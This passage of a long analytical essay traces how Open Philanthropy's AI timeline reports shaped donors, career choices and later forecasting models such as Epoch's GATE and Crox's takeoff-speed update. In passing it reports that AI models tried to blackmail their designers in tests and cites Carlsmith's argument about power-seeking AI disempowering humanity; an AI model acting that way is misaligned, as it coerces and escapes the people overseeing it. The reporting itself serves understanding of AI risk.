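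His dates also follow from a much simpler model than Cotra's. Beckstead described a distribution running from 2022 to 2100, with about twice as much weight on the first years as on the last. If 60% of the probability declines steadily over those 78 years, each year's share starts at about 1.03% and ends at about 0.51%. Between September 2022 and January 2043 the average is about 0.96%, so the chance of AGI by 2043 is

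20.3 years × 0.96% ≈ 19.5%

which is almost exactly the 20% he published. This calculation uses no biological anchors.

There is also direct evidence that Beckstead did not defer to Cotra. In August 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040, which puts more than half of her probability before 2043. Beckstead noted that her timelines had become shorter but kept his own figure at 20%. Their definitions differ somewhat, but anyone who had persuaded him of her new view would have passed the 45% threshold and earned at least $500,000.

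The FTX money that Beckstead directed was independent of Good Ventures, but he had been a programme officer at Open Philanthropy until 2021 and had worked alongside Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson while they were writing. He said he cited Open Philanthropy so heavily because he thought its reports were great work and because he was familiar with them. He might have absorbed much of his colleagues' thinking even if they had never published it, so less of their influence on him can be credited to publication.

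Some readers doubted that the fund should be paying for probabilities. One commenter under Beckstead's announcement pointed out that the value of AI safety grants also depends on how hard the problem is to solve. Cutting the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5% would make the work a tenth as cost-effective, but so would a tenfold increase in the expected cost of solving the problem. The commenter thought the cost estimate would be much easier to change. Another reader worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund did not hold, and that the fund would take their failure as proof that it had been right.

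FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the prize's December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity, saying the prizes would very probably not be paid and encouraging entrants to save their work for the contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. The fund had thought that research like Cotra's could change how it spent its money, but it collapsed before any entry could do so.

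### What other AI safety donors argued from

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can join. *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Longview's undated introduction for major philanthropists, takes its evidence on timing from a survey sent to more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2022. The respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. On average, they put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, at 14%.

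Longview names neither the biological anchors report nor the takeoff model in its introduction. The date it took from the survey is only seven years later than Cotra's median of 2052, and a donor who knows nothing about AI may find a large group of researchers more convincing than one analyst's model. Longview could have written the same introduction if Cotra had never published her report.

When Longview Philanthropy asked the public to donate to its Emerging Challenges Fund, it argued from dangers expected over the next decade, such as AI that makes biological and cyber attacks easier. Although Open Philanthropy has made a series of grants to Longview, including several between $47,500 and $165,000, these evidently did not oblige Longview to advertise its funder's research. Longview may make a different argument to larger donors. It says it sends reports on its private funds directly to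 donors and does not publish them.

Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, made more use of Open Philanthropy's work. In 2024, its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* directed members to four organisations: FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In its summary of the research, the charity expected highly capable AI within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years, but did not say whose forecast this was.

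The Founders Pledge report's discussion of risk clearly draws on Carlsmith. A passage that one reader quoted from the full report refers to "power-seeking APS systems". APS is Carlsmith's abbreviation for AI with advanced capabilities that can plan and is aware of its strategic situation. The passage then considers whether such systems, once deployed, would permanently disempower humanity, which is a step in Carlsmith's argument. The evidence for Cotra's influence is limited to the term "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy was using before she wrote. When another reader asked what "advanced AI" meant, someone who appears to be the report's author replied that the definition was effectively the same as for transformative AI.

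Other funders choose grants in ways that depend little on when transformative AI will arrive. An entry in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking money, appears to describe the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A fund with that purpose mainly has to judge whether an applicant is promising. EA Funds, which runs it, launched a separate Transformative AI Fund in 2026. One of its arguments for giving early was that much more money would soon arrive from other donors. The new fund's name uses Open Philanthropy's term, but this argument relies on a forecast of donations rather than of AI progress.

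The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Someone who appears to be Scott Alexander, and who has sometimes evaluated grants for the fund, described its process in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026. He said the fund hires people for a month or two, and they use common-sense models to move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. His account doesn't mention Cotra's biological anchors report, although, if he is Alexander, he has written two long reviews of it and knows its model better than almost any other grantmaker. A forecast could still have influenced Tallinn's decision to put so much money into AI safety, which comes before any choice between organisations.

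Tallinn, however, had made that decision long before 2020. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and the institute awarded its first AI safety grants in 2015, with money from Elon Musk. Cotra's report cannot be the reason either began giving, although it could have affected how much they gave later. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded their research funder, Schmidt Sciences, in 2024, so it could have relied on the reports from the start. How much Tallinn, the institute or Schmidt Sciences used the reports is unknown, and a fair grade would require studying their grant records.

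### Advice given directly to donors

Open Philanthropy could also influence other donors by telling them where to give. It made a public case for this in October 2025, a month before it changed its name. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its advisers were already helping more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures was funding. It gave four reasons:

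- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some strong projects, which can include conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Policy groups need donors who suit their political setting. A European group, for example, benefits from visibly European money.
- Good Ventures supplies so much of the field's philanthropic money that other donors can correct its blind spots.
- The field as a whole has too little money for the size of the risks.

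The second reason includes a mechanism that is easy to calculate. Many grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their budget, so a dollar from somebody else can allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar of its own. Suppose a grantee does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar then brings the grantee two dollars, which do 3 units of good. Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor has added

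2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 units

or twice what a marginal Good Ventures dollar achieves. To reach five times, the grantee would have to be three times as good as the marginal grant.

This calculation doesn't use a forecast of AI. If an earlier arrival date made all AI safety work twice as valuable, the value of both the recommended grant and the marginal one would double, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The fourth reason doesn't affect the ratio either, since a general shortage of money raises the value of Good Ventures' grants too. The two-to-five-times claim therefore depends on the first three reasons and the advisers' judgement, and the organisation making it wanted more donors to take its advice.

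Coefficient Giving used newer evidence than the reports to persuade donors that AI risk is urgent, although a timeline could also help with that. It said that many experts expected AI to become smarter than people within a decade, that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and that models had tried to blackmail their designers in tests. It also cited a survey in which experts and superforecasters estimated that AI as good as top virologists at certain laboratory troubleshooting would increase the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. Frontier models reached some of those abilities within months.

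Neither Cotra's report nor Davidson's appears in the argument, although both were on Open Philanthropy's reading list of staff work on AI. By 2025 a grantmaker could make the danger plausible by pointing to what existing systems did in tests, and no longer needed a comparison with the brain. The reports would have been more useful to a donor in 2021, when such test results were scarce.

Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, described his own views similarly in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He had worked for years on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. On some level, he expected progress to slow down each year, but it did not. In March 2026 he cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities and a chart by the evaluation group METR that shows how long a task AI can complete. Few people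 had easier access to Cotra and Davidson, yet Berger credits his change of mind to measurements of real systems. Cotra may have had some indirect influence through the idea of time horizons, on which METR's chart depends.

Berger's letter also suggests why long forecasts seldom lead to grants on their own. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had all left the organisation in 2025. Berger wanted researchers who could turn big-picture work into a grant strategy, and he thought a good theoretical paper was still far from a funding plan. An outside donor with no research staff would find it even harder to get from a median forecast of 2050 to the list of grantees that an adviser provides.

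In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than double the previous year's figure. By May 2026, it was advising dozens of outside funders on AI safety, some of whom could give billions. The reason for haste had also changed. The post relied on the expectations of many employees of leading AI companies, who thought AI research would be fully automated within a year or two.

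Donors who follow the advice may still be influenced by the reports without having heard of them. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation's original reasoning about AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That reasoning dates from about a decade ago, before any of the reports, and Cotra's work later estimated the probability more carefully. A donor who accepts a list of recommended grants indirectly relies on some of this thinking, but nobody could tell from the donations how much of the influence came from Cotra's work and how much from Karnofsky's 2016 forecast.

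### Donors with Anthropic wealth

The largest group of new donors will probably come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as not legally binding, and that the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

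Their stated motives do not involve forecasts. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. That was many years before Cotra's report. More recently, Amodei wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help address economic inequality (Fortune, 2026). This is a reason to give money away, but it doesn't favour AI safety over other causes.

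Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, is a more likely source of shared priorities. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives examples. Co-founder Ben Mann wrote a post in 2019, before the biological anchors report, on why he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026. Dario Amodei and fellow co-founder Jack Clark have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities, although Amodei has since distanced himself from the movement.

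Karnofsky is a closer link to the reports. He now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders, and his blog had summarised Cotra's forecast. Employees could easily have met the argument through him. But two other co-founders had also influenced Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were two of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, and Dario Amodei later advised Cotra on her report. If they now give to AI safety because they expect powerful AI soon, they will be acting on a view they helped put into Open Philanthropy's research.

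Coefficient Giving and Longview are well placed to advise these donors. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported worries that the money would reinforce one worldview, because many safety groups already employ people who think much like Anthropic's staff. A donor who wanted to avoid this would have to look beyond the usual advisers. Berger told Smith that he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through his organisation, because they were a collection of individuals.

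Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. Until they choose recipients, they will have made few decisions that a forecast could have changed.

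## Did the reports draw people into AI safety careers?

In 2021 Open Philanthropy was short of people able to do AI safety work, so a forecast that brought a capable student into the field could have been worth more than one that persuaded another donor. But few students would read a 200-page technical draft, so the reports had to reach most of them through blogs, podcasts, courses or friends.

### Karnofsky's blog series

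Karnofsky started his blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021, ten months after Cotra released her draft. In *New blog* (Karnofsky, 2021), he wrote that many posts would be for people who were interested in effective altruism's topics but had no background in them, and he asked readers to share those posts.

Holden Karnofsky's main project was a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He gave his reasons in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Open Philanthropy was basing very large decisions about money and talent on a belief, but he had no written explanation of it to point to. The worldview investigations had since set out parts of the argument so that sceptics could criticise them, but many were too dense for an interested layperson, and nobody had shown how they fitted together. He also thought that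 the foundation was making less progress because so few people shared its worldview.

In his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky makes five claims:

1. Technology could eventually lead to a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy.
2. This could happen much sooner than people expect, because AI could speed up research enormously.
3. Somebody will probably develop AI of this kind during this century.
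4. These claims sound wild, but people already live in an extraordinary period.
5. Humanity is not ready.

The third claim relies on Cotra's model. Karnofsky used it to argue that no AI model had yet performed even 1% as much computation as a human brain. He also argued that by 2100 developers could afford to train models the size of a human brain on very difficult tasks, and perhaps to match all the computation done by evolution.

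The second claim is on the same subject as Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop stopped about two centuries ago because extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restart it, since extra resources would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

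Karnofsky wrote that he could claim little originality. He thanked Open Philanthropy's researchers, especially Cotra and Davidson, and also credited years of conversations with others, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The other three claims draw much less on the reports. The forecast might have influenced someone who changed jobs after reading the series, but so might the charts of economic growth or the idea of a galactic civilisation.

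The series also gave readers a different date from Cotra's. In the final post, *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median was eight years later than hers because he combined her model with several other forecasting methods.

In the same post, Karnofsky suggested that readers learn about AI and policy, move their careers in a relevant direction when they had the chance, and meet others with the same interests. He believed such connections had been one of the biggest reasons people ended up doing high-impact work. He did not want readers to rush into action, because he thought many well-meant steps might do harm. He also offered a form where they could describe their skills, so that he and his colleagues could find them when a grantee had a job to fill.

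Holden Karnofsky's later post *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists the roles he thought most valuable, starting with research and engineering on AI safety. He wrote it for people who already accepted the argument.

Podcasts spread the series further. 80,000 Hours, which had already interviewed Cotra, gave Karnofsky two episodes in 2021. The Dwarkesh Podcast covered the series in an episode that ended with career advice, and Clearer Thinking covered it in *The most important century* (2025), four years after the first posts. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's biological anchors report on his blog in 2022.

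Karnofsky's own career advice depended little on when advanced AI was forecast to arrive. In his second 80,000 Hours episode, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he told people early in their careers to look for something they could become very good at, because most people guess wrongly about where they will be in ten years. He imagined two project managers, one who aims for a job at an effective altruist organisation and one who tries to get better at managing projects. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has an important job that nobody had foreseen, and the second manager can do it.

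The example depends on there being plenty of time. Twenty years from 2021 is 2041, well before Karnofsky's median of 2060. For someone with a median of 2032, the important job would probably come too late.

### How much a date should matter to a career

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median forecast was 2032, took part in Cotra's 2021 question session. He suspected that even if everyone adopted his median, most people would still choose their work by how well it suited them, how tractable it was and how few others were doing it. Cotra accepted that this might be true of many individuals, but she thought many others, "especially early career people", would and should change their actions substantially.

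Age can affect how much a forecast matters to someone's career plans. A 22-year-old considering a six-year doctorate in 2021 would have 23 years after finishing it to influence transformative AI if it arrived in 2050, but only five if it arrived in 2032. In the second case, she might do better to find a research job at once. A 50-year-old professor with a laboratory and students could start work on AI safety straight away in either case.

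There is some evidence that researchers who expect advanced AI sooner are more interested in safety. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, presented arguments about the risks of advanced AI, and asked when they thought AI could do all current human jobs. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that those who expected this sooner were more interested in doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers rarely worried about such AI unless they believed it would arrive at some point.

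This is a correlation, and people who already care about AI risk may be more likely to read and believe early forecasts. Gates also found that a researcher's expected date did not help predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted answered a follow-up question. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new in their work.

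When Gates asked researchers about moving into alignment, they wanted to know which projects were close to their existing skills. A timeline doesn't help much with that. A computer vision specialist could finish Cotra's report convinced that the problem was urgent and still not know what to work on.

### What had influenced people before the reports

Open Philanthropy had its own evidence on how people entered the field. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which tries to improve the distant future, largely by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, published the results.

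Cotra released her draft that September, so the survey overlapped with its first weeks. The survey still works as a baseline because it mostly recorded older influences. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the recorded influences dated from 2015 to 2018.

According to Rose's account of the method, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers and offered each of them $200. About 90% of them (217 people) completed the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours.

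The survey began with open-ended questions. Respondents listed whatever in their lives since the age of 11 had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, then picked the four most important factors. About 62% of the 867 answers Open Philanthropy received did not name a particular person or any of the organisations, written works or groups listed elsewhere in the survey. Some people credited a supportive family or a naturally open mind.

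Among the remaining 38%, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and discussion forums 10%. The listed works therefore made up about

0.38 × 0.15 ≈ 6%

of all the answers, or around 50 of the 867. Any other book or article that somebody named counted towards the 62%.

Respondents gave writing more of the credit, 20–30%, on the questions that asked them to rate all 34 listed organisations, works and groups. They rated the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer as highly as whole organisations. So written arguments could change careers before 2020, although these three writers had written for the public for years, and on much broader questions than when AI would arrive.

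The most influential items on the list in Rose and Zabel's survey scored about 40 times as much as the least influential, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than a hundred times as much as the rest. Given these results, the reports would have had to be very unusual to account for a large share of later recruits.

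### What people credited in 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, when the reports and the blog series had been out for some time. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for recruiting and training people, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. They again named up to four main influences, without a list to choose from. The table shows some of their answers.

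| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |
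| Cold Takes | 5 | 2% |

Five people named Karnofsky's blog, which hosts the series but also covers many other subjects. At best, all five were giving something built on the reports as a reason for a career decision, which is the third level of use. The reports themselves are not on Bergal's full list, but it includes only answers with at least five mentions, so up to four people could have named Cotra's report. Others may have been thinking of it when they answered "Open Philanthropy", though they could equally have meant a grant or a job.

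Respondents often mentioned writing as an influence. The writers in the table, Singer, Toby Ord (who wrote *The Precipice*) and Cold Takes received 106 mentions in total, and Cold Takes accounted for less than 5% of them. But most of the others began publishing long before Cold Takes, and a respondent could easily have read Yudkowsky at 15, years before Karnofsky's series existed.

The survey's timing also worked against the series. Rose had observed in 2020 that people usually took two to four years after first hearing about these ideas to become involved enough for Open Philanthropy's advisers to notice them. A student who discovered the series in autumn 2021 might not have been noticed until between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025. Bergal warned that the answers mainly reflected influences from 2020 to 2022, and that the survey was out of date as a guide to what works now.

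The same difficulty applies to courses. AGI Safety Fundamentals got only five mentions in 2023, but BlueDot Impact, which now runs courses of this kind, has become much better known. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named BlueDot's courses more often than any other way to prepare for a job. But the question was about training, and a course can be excellent preparation for people who decided to enter the field for some other reason.

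### What the surveys could miss

These results probably understate the influence of written work somewhat, because of how Open Philanthropy found its respondents. In 2020 it relied on advisers who knew many people in the field, and in 2023 it got some names from the organisations that ran groups and training programmes.

Suppose 100 people enter the field after reading a report alone, and another 100 through university groups. The advisers know 10 of the readers and 40 of the group members, because group members go to events. In a survey of those 50 people, 80% will credit the groups, although the groups brought in only half of the recruits.

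A similar problem affected a survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers to the field. One of its organisers commented under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* that about half of the respondents had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Anyone using the survey to learn what draws people into the field would therefore have concluded that videos matter a great deal.

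Some biases favoured Open Philanthropy. In 2020, its staff could see who had given each answer, and respondents might have credited the foundation for organisations it funded. The staff suggested ignoring the foundation's own ranking for both reasons. In 2023, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, and she acknowledged that the funder's involvement might have reminded them of such programmes. It should have reminded them of the foundation's research too, so the small number of mentions of Cold Takes is somewhat stronger evidence that it had little influence.

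The answers also depend on memory, and a retreat or a job offer is easier to recall than a gradual change in when someone expects powerful AI. People may credit the friend who persuaded them without knowing where the friend got the argument. Some of the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours could have heard Cotra or Karnofsky on its podcast, and a student who joined a reading group might have come across their forecasts there. The surveys cannot separate the influence of the forecasts from that of everything else 80,000 Hours and the reading groups did.

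Both surveys also left out people who had lost interest in AI safety. For example, a physicist who lost interest because a forecast based on nematode worms seemed absurd would not have been invited.

### How some people say they entered the field

Bergal also collected the stories of nine people who had recently joined the field. None of the nine mentions the biological anchors report, the takeoff model or the "most important century" series. She chose people whose work she admired and meant their stories as illustrations, so they can't show how common each route into the field is, but they show how beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive can affect a career.

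Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. Cotra's report should have been able to change that kind of belief, but he credits an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends. He also became more worried as language models improved. He thinks he might not have got his job without a conversation with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat.

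Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says that *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, convinced him that AI was the most pressing of these threats and that he should work on it immediately. He had not expected AGI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, during a physics doctorate. He ranks the book second among his influences, after his university's effective altruism group.

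The third item on his list is a 2022 workshop in Berkeley, where he met Cotra and Karnofsky. Cotra also appears in another of the nine stories. Max Nadeau got to know her while he was an intern at Redwood, and she later offered him a job at Open Philanthropy. He had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on the problem until he met people at Harvard who were. Both men mention Cotra as someone they met, and neither says that her forecast persuaded him.

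Neel Nanda gives the least weight to any single argument. He discovered LessWrong at 14, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, and still expected to go into finance. On a call, 80,000 Hours convinced him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it, and put him in touch with people in the field. He then spent a year on three internships, took a job at Anthropic, and now works at Google DeepMind.

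### Were the readers already committed?

Several of these people were interested in AI risk long before 2020. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, was given a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and chose his later studies to prepare for AI safety work. If most readers of Cotra's report were already planning to work on AI safety, as he was, the report could have changed their research topic or their sense of urgency, but it could not have brought them into the field.

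The wider effective altruism movement was also turning towards AI before the reports came out. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys people in the movement, found that their average rating of AI risk as a cause had risen since 2015, while their rating of global poverty had steadily fallen. The last survey in that comparison opened on 11 November 2020 (Wildeford, 2020, *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey*), two months after Cotra released her draft. Her report can't explain a trend that began five years earlier. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the average could have risen because different people were answering, even if few individuals had changed their minds.

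An earlier date could still give someone already committed a reason to start sooner. A pseudonymous LessWrong writer describes this situation in *Prometheus's Shortform*. Working on AI alignment "was always the plan", but the writer wanted to become established and earn enough money first, and believed there was "all the time in the world". In autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the writer left a cybersecurity job and accepted a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to study for a year.

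The writer attributes that decision to frustration at having delayed for so long, although a forecast might well have brought it forward. Cotra's original median of about 2050 would have given little reason to resign, since it was still 28 years away.

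## Which later forecasts and research groups were built on them?

Other forecasters used the reports more directly than donors or recruits did. Their borrowing is also easier to check, because anyone can compare a new model's formulas and inputs with the old ones. Most kept Cotra's basic method, in which computation grows until it meets a requirement, but changed the numbers.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the group behind the guide to biological anchors, started in 2022 with seven members. In *Announcing Epoch*, it said it wanted to clarify when and how developers would build transformative AI, a term it defined much as Cotra had. It worked closely with Open Philanthropy, and Davidson was one of its two named advisers. Two of its early publications explained Cotra's report and Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors.

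Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the work. The table combines grants announced by Open Philanthropy with later ones listed in Epoch AI's *Support Us*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| After June 2022 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" on AI |
| 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
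| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | – |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total about $43.7 million, more than half of it from October 2026. The smaller early grant is labeled with Open Philanthropy's own term for the kind of research that produced Cotra's report.

Epoch might still have existed without the reports. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, recalls in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it began as an effort to collect and organise data on AI models. Its most cited paper, on the computation used to train more than 100 models, came out before the group announced itself. Gathering those figures did not require estimates based on biological anchors, and Epoch's later clients have included Google, British officials and an energy research institute. The reports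 more likely influenced which questions the group asked first and how soon it found a large funder.

Hobbhahn later left Epoch AI to found Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to help AI automate work.

Epoch's modelling shows Davidson's influence more clearly. The *Takeoff speeds report* credits Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch with coding the takeoff model and creating its online calculator, takeoffspeeds.com. In 2025 Epoch released its own economic model, GATE. As in Davidson's model, AI automates more tasks as effective compute grows. Davidson had set the growth of investment largely by hand, and he considered it a significant weakness that his model left out firms' profit motives. In GATE, investors put money into chips and AI because they expect a return.

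In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE's technical report, Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE did better than earlier models at tracing how the income from automation pays for new chip factories. But he believed its assumptions effectively left out AI that does research faster or better than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less dramatic than his own median. He also had trouble seeing what GATE added to Davidson's model, and he thought Davidson's report was much better suited to AI forecasters.

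### The error in algorithmic progress

Epoch's data later revealed the largest error in both of Open Philanthropy's models. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put Epoch's newer figures into Davidson's model and found that effective compute was growing much faster than Davidson had assumed. Alexander used this review in Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's date now looked too late. Crox's figures for annual growth are about 2.5 times in the original calculator and about 12 times in Epoch's trend, a wider gap than Alexander's 3.6 and 10.7.

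Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms improved. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch estimated 200%, or a factor of three. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they didn't account for companies running each training job for longer.

The simplified example, with its gap of 12 orders of magnitude, can separate these errors. Dividing the expected growth factor of 3.6 by 1.3 for algorithms leaves about 2.8 for computation. Epoch's figure for computation alone happens to be 3.6 too.

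| Correction | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Computation only | 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8 × 3 ≈ 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes more than eight of the ten years.

In Davidson's full model, Crox found that Epoch's growth rates moved the date when AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of his revision depends on a judgement about what AI could already do. He supposed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's estimates put six orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so 2.5% leaves about 5.3. Crox estimated that the best systems of the time had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, which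 puts the requirement for full automation at

10²⁷ × 10⁵·³ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios with different assumptions, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027–28 and in 2035. His overall estimate was about 2030.

Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but those numbers account for only about half of the change. Crox acknowledged that the automation figure was more debatable and hard to ground in data. He relied partly on a METR test in which late-2024 systems scored about as well as human researchers given four hours for the same work.

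Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. She took the 16-month halving time from the study of image classifiers and lengthened it to two or three years. Epoch's threefold annual gain is equivalent to halving every seven or eight months. Alexander's explanation is that image classification was an easy task with little left to improve, while researchers at the frontier of AI still had many improvements to find.

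In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. A reply that appears to be Alexander's pointed out that only one study had tried to measure what she needed. In the simplified example, using that study's 16-month figure without slowing it gives growth of about 4.7 times a year and a crossing in 2038. Her caution therefore explains less than half of the error. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened her timelines through several other changes, so a reasonable 2020 version of the model could have given an earlier date.

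Even the threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines efficiency gains by how much less training computation is needed to reach a given level of ability. But some innovations help only at large scale, which is partly true of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Others improve one model and don't carry over to the next. Crox's slowest scenario assumes algorithms improve by only 1.5 times a year.

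Crox's review had few readers at first. One was puzzled that it had a tenth as many LessWrong upvotes as a recent fictional story about an AI takeover.

### Criticism of the takeoff model

Crox changed the inputs to Davidson's model but kept most of its structure. A critic on the EA Forum examined the code and objected to that structure.

Someone who uses the calculator chooses the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, T, and the gap between that and the amount needed for 20% of them, G. The code works out the other levels from a fixed formula. AI that can do 20% of tasks needs T ÷ G, and AI that can do 5% needs

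T ÷ G^(9.5/7)

With Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ for T and 10⁴ for G, the 20% level is 10³² FLOP and the 5% level is about 4 × 10³⁰.

Suppose a user thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson does, but agrees with him about the 20% level. T becomes 10³⁹ and G becomes 10⁷. The 5% level then falls to about 3 × 10²⁹, so the easiest tasks need only a twelfth as much compute to automate as before. In the model, investors "wake up" and put far more money into AI once it can do 6% of tasks. The user's more pessimistic view of hard tasks therefore brings the investment boom forward by about two and a half years.

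The critic rewrote the code so that the lower levels depended only on the 20% level. The early milestones then stayed where they were, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson commented on the criticism before it was published, and the critic thanked him for improving it substantially. On this point, he replied that if tasks are bunched closely together above the 20% level, they are probably more bunched below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but few people using the calculator would know they were assuming it. Davidson had also explained in the report that he chose the curve partly for convenience and expected the real one to look different. Crox changed the curve's shape and found little effect on the date of full automation. The problem probably matters more for the years before takeoff than for when AGI arrives.

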